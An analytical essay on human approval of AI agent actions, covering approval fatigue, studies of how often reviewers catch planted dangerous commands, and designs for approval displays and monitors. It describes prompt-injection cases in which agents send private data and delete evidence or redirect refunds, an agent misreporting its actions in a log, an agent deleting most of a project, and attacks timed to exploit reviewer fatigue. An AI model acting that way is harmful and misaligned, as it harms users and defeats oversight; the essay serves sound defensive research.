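where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d is the catch rate, L is the loss if the wrong action runs, and c is the cost of the interruption. Four of the questions are mainly about L: whether someone can undo the action, whether it leaves the boundary, how many items it touches and whether it changes permissions. The other two are about p, since an agent is more likely to be wrong when it has guessed the target or read a stranger's instructions.

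Suppose one email in a thousand is wrong (p = 0.001) and a wrong one costs the company $5,000. The employee earns $60 an hour and takes 16 seconds to answer a request, so c is about $0.27. In a study by Anthropic, paid testers refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. Using that rate for d, a request prevents an average loss of 0.001 × 0.136 × $5,000 = $0.68, which is more than it costs. Testers in the study who had already seen 50 or more requests caught only about 5%. At that rate, a request prevents an average loss of $0.25, slightly less than it costs.

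Other illustrative values show how quickly the answer changes:

| Action | p | L | Worth of a request at d = 13.6% | Worth of a request at d = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the wrong label on an internal note | 0.001 | $50 | $0.01 | Less than $0.01 |
| Send a damaging email | 0.001 | $5,000 | $0.68 | $0.25 |
| Send the same email to an address from a stranger's message | 0.01 | $5,000 | $6.80 | $2.50 |
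| Delete the customer database | 0.001 | $100,000 | $13.60 | $5.00 |

At $0.27 per request, asking for confirmation is worth the cost for the database even if the reviewer is tired, but not for the label, however attentive the reviewer is. The reviewer's catch rate affects the decision only for the ordinary email.

The rule leaves out correct actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses. If f is the chance that a person refuses a correct action and W is what that refusal costs, the full rule is to ask when

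p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose a wrong refusal costs $20, because the Hartley contact never hears about the cancellation and turns up for the call. If the employee wrongly refuses 1% of correct emails, the cost of each request rises by $0.20 to $0.47. The request is still worthwhile at a catch rate of 13.6%. If she wrongly refuses 3%, the cost rises to $0.87 and the request is no longer worthwhile. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of requests. Some of those refusals must be correct, so 3% is better treated as an upper limit on wrong refusals for that product.

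The rule also treats each request separately, even though people become less attentive as requests accumulate. In Anthropic's study, the catch rate fell from 17% to 5% over long sessions. If 50 trivial requests caused the same drop before a request to delete the customer database, the value of the database request would fall from $17 to $5. Spread over the 50 trivial requests, the lost $12 adds $0.24 to the cost of each, which nearly doubles it.

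The least reliable input to this calculation is p, the error rate. At a catch rate of 5%, asking for confirmation of the $5,000 email is worthwhile if the assistant is wrong once in 900 emails but not if it is wrong once in 1,000. No company can measure its agent's error rate that precisely, especially when an attacker can raise it. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking actions than for deciding close calls. It also relies on averages, so a small company that couldn't survive the loss of its database has reason to ask for confirmation even when the formula favours not asking.

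### Confirm everything or select?

If an agent needs confirmation for every write, nobody has to predict which actions are dangerous. A developer only needs to know which tools write, and ordinary code can enforce the rule. Chi adds that confirmation is hard to introduce later, because users accustomed to an agent that runs without asking will see each new request as a step backwards. He recommends requiring confirmation for every write at first, then exempting tools one at a time. He claims that this rule prevents most incidents with agents, but he offers no data.

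Choosing which actions need confirmation by category can fail because a category judged safe may include harmful actions. Willison (2026) gave an example in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, on the day the feature launched. By default, auto mode let Claude install outside software packages that a project already listed. A compromised version of one such package, LiteLLM, was circulating that morning, and a project that hadn't fixed the exact version could have installed it under this rule. A person would probably have approved the installation too, since the request would have shown only a familiar command.

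The argument for confirming only some operations is that too many requests lead people to remove the approval step. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users inside OpenAI switched to a mode with no enforced limits. A sizable minority wrote allow rules for every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval. At 16 seconds each, that is 3.2 hours of work, or $192. With a model reviewing them, three reached the user, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the actions the model approved were dangerous.

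Chi accepts much of this. He writes that users who see a fifth request within a minute click without reading, and that this is worse than no request because it gives an illusion of safety. He proposes grouping requests and exempting low-risk cases, which is a form of selection. The practical disagreement is therefore about whether an action that nobody has considered should need confirmation by default. If it doesn't, the action runs without anyone seeing it, whereas a request would at least reach a person, though perhaps an inattentive one.

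Whether an agent asks about every write or only some should depend on how many it makes. An office assistant that makes ten writes a day could ask about all of them in less than three minutes of its user's time, and ten requests are few enough to read. A coding agent that makes hundreds would exhaust its user's attention by midday, so its developers have to choose which writes need confirmation.

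A busier office assistant can combine the two approaches. It can write drafts in the employee's mailbox and add events with no guests to her calendar without asking. It can ask before it emails an outsider, changes many records at once or gives anyone new access. It should also ask before it uses a tool that nobody has classified. The company can write a deny rule for the few actions that no employee should approve with a click.

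## How often do people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it?

Asking for approval is worth the interruption only if the reviewer has a fair chance of refusing a bad action. To measure that chance, researchers need requests they already know to be dangerous. Developers can easily count how often users click "Allow", but that number is hard to interpret because ordinary usage data doesn't label the dangerous requests.

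### Approval rates in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The company didn't explain the rise. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue. Suppose 1,000 requests include 30 that the user should refuse. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the bad ones. In general,

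approval rate = 1 − p × d − (1 − p) × f

where p is the agent's error rate, d the catch rate and f the rate of wrong refusals. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and f stays the same, catching every dangerous request instead of none lowers the approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a user may refuse a harmless command because she wants the agent to do the job another way.

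Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve, but they can dislike a plan's approach without seeing any danger in it. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands suggests that people read plans more closely, but neither rate measures how many dangerous commands they approve.

Settings files are stronger evidence that people find the approval requests tiresome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written by hand an allow rule for shell commands, which are text commands to the operating system. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had almost equally permissive rules, for programs such as Python. If all three figures are shares of active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. The share of users who had written a rule was growing by about five percentage points every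 five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Some of these users may have had good reason to skip the requests, for example because they ran the agent in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside. Others may supervise the agent by interrupting it when needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

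### How users describe their own reviewing

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). One interviewee complained that reviewing defeats the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

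A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because the answers were self-reported. More than three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. If that is accurate, people should do relatively well when a request is obviously dangerous.

### An experiment with planted commands

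To test this for its August 2026 post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

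The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
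| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points either way. The table also suggests that people and auto mode's classifier tend to miss the same commands. People refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of six. Blocking every command that either the person or the classifier rejected would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone.

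Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven or a small group of vigilant people catches nearly all of them while everyone else catches almost none. In the second case, a company could improve detection by choosing its reviewers well.

The catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue. The post leaves out how many testers got that far and how the organisers chose when to make the swap. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner than testers who read, so the late group may have contained more fast clickers. If so, part of the fall came from a change in who was answering rather than from fatigue.

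Anthropic sells the product that won this comparison, and it published the result in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. No independent group has repeated the experiment. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had little to lose if something broke. Some may have reasoned, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

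The planted commands may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because a swapped-in command has no particular connection to the surrounding work, while an overeager agent's proposal at least fits the task. For that reason, 13.6% could make human reviewers look better than they are.

The post's most important omission is a false-positive rate for either side. A reviewer who refused everything would have caught all the dangerous commands but blocked all the harmless ones too. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version of auto mode on 10,000 of its employees' actions, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so the classifier probably didn't outperform the testers by blocking indiscriminately. But those were different actions, and no comparable figure exists for the testers. If they refused harmless requests nearly as often as dangerous ones, judgement had little to do with their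 143 catches.

The experiment also measured how people ordinarily click through approval prompts, which is a poor guide to careful review by someone who knows the system. Anthropic makes this distinction in its March post, where it concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for a user who examines every action. In its August post, it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

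### A higher catch rate in an everyday setting

People did much better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. In one group, 34 people had to allow or refuse each of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

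This group refused 59.6% of the overreach and only 5.9% of the required actions, spending about eight seconds on each request. The refusal rate varied widely by action. It was 79% for posting publicly that the user was travelling, and 65% for permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading recent bank transactions. Only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding the airport call, the group refused 68% of the overreach.

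The conditions were very different from those in Anthropic's experiment.

| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 1,053 professional testers | 34 people from outside the software industry |
| Their main job | Coding tasks | Supervising the assistant |
| What the request showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Requests per session | More than 50 for some testers | 18 |
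| Bad requests | One per session | 7 of the 18 |
| Bad requests refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |
| Harmless requests refused | Not published | 5.9% |

Almost every difference made the job easier for Yan's participants. They had also just judged sample actions involving spending, sending, deleting and private data, so the subject was fresh in their minds. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

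An employee who gets ten requests a day from an office assistant, each showing an email's recipient and text, is reviewing something closer to Yan's descriptions than to shell commands. But she is busy with other work, and far fewer than 39% of the assistant's proposals will be wrong. Yan's reviewers let through two in five of the unrequested actions, and that result is therefore better read as what people can do under favourable conditions than as a forecast for an office.

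### Noticing that an agent has been hijacked

In Yan's study, the wording of each request revealed what the assistant was about to do, but a hijacked agent may reveal much less. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people notice when an attacker has hijacked their agent. The 303 participants, most of whom used language models frequently or every day, each completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Every task contained an attack. In the email task, a malicious message caused the agent to send private information and then delete the evidence.

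After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Of those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7% could also correctly describe what the attack had done. Suspicion alone might lead someone to refuse an outgoing email, but it wouldn't help them work out what information had already leaked.

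Neither figure measures how often people catch a dangerous action, because participants weren't deciding whether to allow the harmful step and were questioned after it had happened. An approval prompt that showed the outgoing email might have alerted more of them. But "unsure" is an easy answer to give, and because every task contained an attack, we can't tell from the study how many people would have said it when nothing was wrong.

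Stronger warnings raised the share of participants who noticed a problem, to 20.0% with a reminder beside every response and to 25.0% with an alert that interrupted the work. With the interrupting alert, 17.2% identified the attack correctly. This alert helped most when participants could check the output easily. It raised the share who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% when the agent was writing a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task.

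These percentages are approximate because the paper gives inconsistent group sizes. Its methods section describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its results tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of 14.1% fits the sizes in the tables.

Li and colleagues also claim that technical experts are more susceptible than other users, which they call the "expert's paradox". With only the disclaimer, 6.8% of experts noticed something, compared with 9.6% of general users. That gap could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that expertise gave no visible protection.

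### Failures in real use

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of damaged or leaked files. User review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request contained too little information for the user to make an informed decision. Six reports involved both problems.

In most of these cases, nobody reviewed the action, so the reports are better evidence that people remove the approval step than that they misjudge the actions they are asked to approve. The reports also can't provide a catch rate, because people rarely file public reports about dangerous commands they refused.

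Uninformative approval requests can tempt users to turn approval off. When one user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, Codex's approval request showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched the result. The request also offered to stop asking about the editing command, which can change any file the agent can write to. Other users turned off a protection to finish a single job. One Cursor user unblocked deletions so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

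When people turn off approval requests, they have no chance to catch dangerous actions, which lowers the overall catch rate. If a quarter of sessions run without requests and users catch 13.6% of dangerous actions in the rest, they catch about 10% overall, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in both kinds of session. Dangerous actions may well be more common in the sessions without requests, because people bypass permissions when they want an agent to work alone for a long time.

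Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

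These users were working on real projects, so unlike the paid testers, they had something to lose. But they chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been working on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of them would involve serious harm even if auto mode prevented none.

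### Why attention fades

Security researchers were studying ignored warnings long before people had AI agents to supervise. Salerno and colleagues' summary of this work reports that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often didn't understand them. In studies of browser warnings and other security dialogs, a warning's appearance affected how people responded. People also paid less attention to a dialog after seeing it many times with no bad result, an effect called habituation.

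Approval requests are likely to cause habituation because they look alike, arrive often, and nearly always turn out fine when people click "Allow". Approving also lets the work continue, while refusing means stopping to explain what was wrong.

The reviewer is usually also trying to finish another task. One participant in Li and colleagues' study reported missing the risk alerts because "I was more focused on solving problems", which the researchers call task-focused tunnelling. The employee who asked for the Hartley call to be cancelled wants it off her calendar, so she is likely to read the approval request for signs that the job is getting done.

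Even a reviewer who pays full attention may miss a dangerous action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), which proposes a different design for approval requests, points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. Suppose the office assistant asks to update a supplier's bank details, and the request shows a familiar company and a plausible account number. To catch the problem, the employee would have to know that the number came from a stranger's email, which the assistant read 20 steps earlier.

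### Why people miss rare dangers

Dangerous requests are rare, and people are worse at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for targets such as weapons in X-rays of bags. In the first experiment on the effect, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when 1% did, according to a later study, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

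Trained professionals show the effect in their real work. Breast screening finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during routine screening than in the single set. Like Anthropic, the researchers hid known dangers among ordinary items, but these reviewers were experts doing their own jobs.

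People could miss rare targets because they get worse at recognising them or because they become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats each request as giving the reviewer an impression of danger, which she compares with a threshold. Her sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart dangerous and harmless requests are in her impressions:

d′ = z(share of dangerous requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

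Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The threshold, called the criterion, is how dangerous a request has to seem before the reviewer refuses it. Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses without changing the reviewer's sensitivity.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't change reliably. Professionals and novices didn't differ reliably. The 1.8 figure may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

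The same distinction applies to the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic didn't publish how often testers refused harmless requests, so the table below uses an assumed rate of 3% for early in a session, which is how often Claude Code's real users refuse requests of all kinds.

| | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% (assumed) | 0.93 |
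| After 50 requests, if sensitivity fell | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| After 50 requests, if only the threshold rose | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

Both explanations fit the published numbers, but they need different remedies. If tired reviewers can no longer tell the requests apart, they need rest or clearer information, but if they have only become readier to say yes, they need something that makes them readier to refuse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments that produced a similar shift by inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback after each answer. People stayed readier to report a target after targets became rare again. A company could try something similar by planting harmless test requests that look dangerous, though reviewers would also wrongly refuse more requests. Yan's participants had a d′ of about 1.8, so they were far better at telling good requests from bad ones than the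 testers would be under either assumption.

Feedback can also make the problem worse. The threshold rose more in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because they kept seeing how rare targets were. People who approve an agent's actions get misleading feedback, because an approval with no visible consequence seems correct even if the action secretly sent data to an attacker.

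The research on rare targets applies only partly to approving agent actions, because looking for a weapon in an image is a different task from judging whether an email is appropriate. Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few went below 1%. Dangerous agent actions may be much rarer. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the effect reverses, and people count more borderline items as targets.

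An attacker can exploit fading attention by making the dangerous request arrive after many routine ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

A company can make its approval step less safe by asking for approval more often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues this using a simulated reviewer who tires. It contrasts someone who gets 300 requests and approves the malicious one with someone who gets five and reads each one. The result depends on how quickly the simulated reviewer tires, which the paper didn't measure in people.

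A small test with people in Yan's study didn't show the same benefit. For a second group of 44 participants, a model approved the actions it judged safe and passed on the other ten of the 18, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants saw fewer requests, and 70% of those requests were bad, so fatigue and the rarity of bad requests should have affected them less. They refused 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the people who answered all 18 requests. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and participants who knew a model had checked the other actions may have reviewed less carefully.

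## What should an approval request show?

Even a reviewer who reads every word can judge only what the approval request shows her. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to deal with the morning's customer email. A fraudster posing as Hartley, a customer, has sent a new bank account for refunds, and the assistant proposes updating Hartley's record. Whether the employee notices the fraud depends partly on how the harness describes the update.

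### Four ways to show the same update

| Display | What the employee sees |
|---|---|
| Raw call | `update_record(id=2093, field="refund_acct", value="...9026")` |
| Model's paraphrase | "Update Hartley's details as they requested" |
| Preview of the change | Hartley, refund account: ending 3318 → ending 9026 |
| Statement of the consequence | "Hartley's next refund, $1,840 on Friday, will go to the account ending 9026. That number came from an email sent today by an address that isn't in the customer database." |

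The raw call is exact, but the employee has to know that 2093 is Hartley, and the call doesn't show that the record already holds a different account. If the assistant made the update by running a script, she would see only the script's name.

The paraphrase is easy to read, but the model that proposed the action wrote it. If the fraudster's email has misled the model, the paraphrase repeats the mistake, and "as they requested" attributes the fraudster's request to the customer. Agents also misreport their actions when nobody is attacking them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who was ordering a pizza through a browser agent. The agent's log listed three items added to the cart when only two had been, and the participant believed the log. The harness should therefore fill in the tool, the target and the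 values itself, and label any explanation the model wrote as the model's.

Ordinary code produces a preview by comparing the stored value with the proposed one. A preview can be much shorter than the command it describes. For example, Codex showed a script for replacing one word in a file, and Zhong and colleagues reduce it to one line with the file's name, the old text and the new text.

Software often can't work out what a script will change without running it. Zhong and colleagues' experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the script run but holds its changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. In one illustration, YoloFS shows the user that a script added an attacker's login key and deleted a security log, and the user can discard both changes. In a test on 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS held every change for review, but the test didn't measure how often people would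 notice the damage. YoloFS can't recall an email sent outside the company or make an agent forget a password it has read.

A preview of the Hartley update would show the employee that the account number is changing, but she would still have to work out that the new number came from a stranger and that a refund is due on Friday. A statement of the consequence would include both facts, but the harness can write one only if it has recorded where the number came from.

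### When the next step looks harmless

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a case in which even an accurate preview of the next step would mislead. An agent is reconciling a company's invoices from suppliers, and its user wants the outside auditor to receive "summary totals only". While working, the agent reads a supplier's note with planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to email that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. But the email would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user had told the agent not to send.

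The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action to earlier steps. A local violation is visible in the action itself, as when an agent asks to send the same file to a forbidden recipient. Highlighting the recipient's name helps with local violations but not with the invoice case.

A complete log of the agent's steps contains the missing evidence, but the reviewer has to find the two relevant entries and connect them. The researchers designed a display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that connects them for her. It quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it shows a statement that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and that the email would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the log entries that support this statement. She still has to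 compare it with the restriction, because the display doesn't label the action a violation.

Separate monitoring software supplies these facts by recording the agent's calls and their effects, without relying on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file, the monitor records which data the agent used and where that data originally came from. If `report.csv` becomes `final.csv`, the new file keeps its link to the invoice rows.

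An approval request that shows only where the data came from can raise a false alarm. A legitimate file of totals comes from raw invoice rows, since the agent has to add them up. The reviewer needs to know whether the agent copied the rows or only summed them, so it helps to let her open the supporting entries.

### An experiment with four displays

The researchers tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer used one of four displays and made 12 decisions, six about harmless requests and six about unsafe ones, for 960 in total. The scenarios involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some ran to 12 steps.

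| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

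Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the full log than with the short description, and another 8.3 points lower with the ledger, which presented the same facts in a different arrangement. The ledger's advantage over the full log may not be real. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each display, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory.

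Approvals of harmless actions also fell, by 5.9 points, but people got better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Their sensitivity (d′) works out at about 1.3 with the short description, 1.5 with exact details, 1.6 with the log and 1.8 with the ledger.

The ledger made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved seven of 30 such requests with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. The researchers suggest that one sentence may compress too much when data has passed through several files, and that a small diagram of the chain might work better.

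Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so its catch rates don't apply to an office where unsafe requests are rare and reviewers become more willing to approve. For a rough estimate, suppose reviewers tell safe requests from unsafe ones as well as they did in the study, but refuse only 1% of harmless requests. Under the standard bell-curve model, they would catch about 14% of unsafe requests with the short description and 29% with the ledger, compared with 45% and 76% in the study. Reviewers would still catch about twice as many with the ledger, but they would miss most unsafe requests.

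Every consequence statement that the volunteers saw was correct. In real use, the monitor has to produce these statements, so the researchers tested it separately on 120 steps that broke a user's rule. It flagged 107, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless steps. It caught 86% of cumulative violations, but 60% when the researchers removed its record of which files came from which, and 64% when some of the agent's activity went unrecorded. A company whose tools don't report everything they do should therefore expect some dangerous requests to arrive without a warning.

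The monitor can also block actions itself. In tests with one agent, it blocked every step that it flagged or couldn't judge. Unsafe actions then went through in six of 120 runs, down from 52, while the number of harmless runs completed fell from 104 to 100. The agents ran on small, older models, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the attacks would work on today's products. The researchers propose sending only the unclear cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

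### Faster review and misplaced confidence

Well-organized evidence can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI, a research agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three of those six participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the right answer. Participants found the display long and repetitive, but a shorter summary might have left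 out the estimated price.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with claims linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. Still, participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price, but several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach looked sensible. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

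In the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full record of steps and linked each item to its evidence. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. They took about 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one, but this difference is also uncertain because the study was small. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one.

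The researchers suspect that green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had added the marks by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a check mark even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the experiment with four displays, by contrast, people's confidence matched their accuracy better with the ledger than with the log, possibly because the ledger's statements were always true. Nobody has yet tested how people respond to a ledger that presents false statements as certain, and the ledger's designers say this study is needed next.

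Participants in these three studies mostly checked finished answers and had several minutes for each, so the results are only indirect evidence about approval requests. They are still a reason not to put a green check mark beside "Recipient approved" in the invoice case, because the mark, though accurate, would encourage the reviewer to stop looking.

### Showing whether an action can be undone

People who approve agent actions at work also want to know how bad a mistake could be. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners were less likely to allow a file deletion than other requests. Their caution depended on both the word "delete" and whether they could recover the file. One interviewee relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes, and asked agents "why do you want to delete this?"

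The researchers recommend that requests show whether the action is reversible and how to reverse it, with a stronger warning when it is irreversible. For example, one deletion request might read "You can restore this entry from the trash for 30 days", and another "This permanently deletes the entry for 12 people". The researchers based this recommendation on what people said about their own habits, and didn't build such a request or test whether it changes decisions.

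Telling reviewers that an action can be undone could also make them careless, so the request has to cover all of the action's consequences. In the Hartley case, the employee can restore the old account number at any time, but she may not be able to recover a refund that has already gone to the fraudster. Calling the change "reversible" would therefore mislead her about the money. The harness should take the recovery details from the database or trash folder, since an agent may be wrong about them, as Replit's agent was about its rollback.

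In the survey, 67.3% of practitioners were less likely to approve a request that didn't match what they had asked for. To make that comparison, reviewers need to see their original instruction, especially if they gave it an hour ago. Many reviewers look at only part of a request; 31.8% said they check the named file and 25.2% the command or title. They may miss a warning below a long script, so the most important fact belongs in the title.

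Reviewers sometimes want an answer other than yes or no. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, four of the 12 participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with his refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose separate answers for refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The employee could refuse only this change to Hartley's account, or forbid any change to bank details that relies on an email.

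### The parts of a good request

A request for the Hartley update could combine these findings as follows. The employee's approval would apply only to the exact values on the screen. The percentages come from the experiment with four displays.

| Part of the request | In the Hartley case | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action, filled in by the harness | "Change the refund account for Hartley (record 2093)" | Unsafe approvals were 43.3% with exact details and 55.0% without |
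| The user's own words | "Deal with this morning's customer email" | Unsafe approvals were 32.5% with the user's restriction and a full log, but nobody tested the restriction alone |
| The old and new values | "Ending 3318 → ending 9026" | Zhong and colleagues found 31 reports of misuse involving uninformative requests, but ran no experiment on previews for people |
| The consequence and the source of the details | "Friday's $1,840 refund will go to an account named in a stranger's email" | Unsafe approvals were 24.2% with a consequence statement and 32.5% with the log, a gap that could be chance |
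| Links to the evidence, with gaps marked | "Open the email. Nobody has confirmed the sender." | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found more confidence in missed errors when a display presented the agent's claims as verified, but nobody has tested this remedy |
| What someone can undo | "You can restore the old number, but you may not recover a refund" | Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study described weighing this, but nobody has tested showing it |
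| More than two answers | "Allow", "Refuse", "Refuse all bank changes from email" | A few participants in two small studies wanted more choice |

Reviewers took 17 seconds longer per decision with the ledger than with the short description, which costs $0.28 for an employee who earns $60 an hour. If the ledger raises the catch rate from 14% to 29%, as in the calculation above, and one action in 1,000 is wrong, the extra reading is worth its cost when a mistake would cost more than about $1,900. Wrongly redirecting a customer's refunds could easily cost that much. A request to correct a typo in a phone number only needs to show the old and new values.

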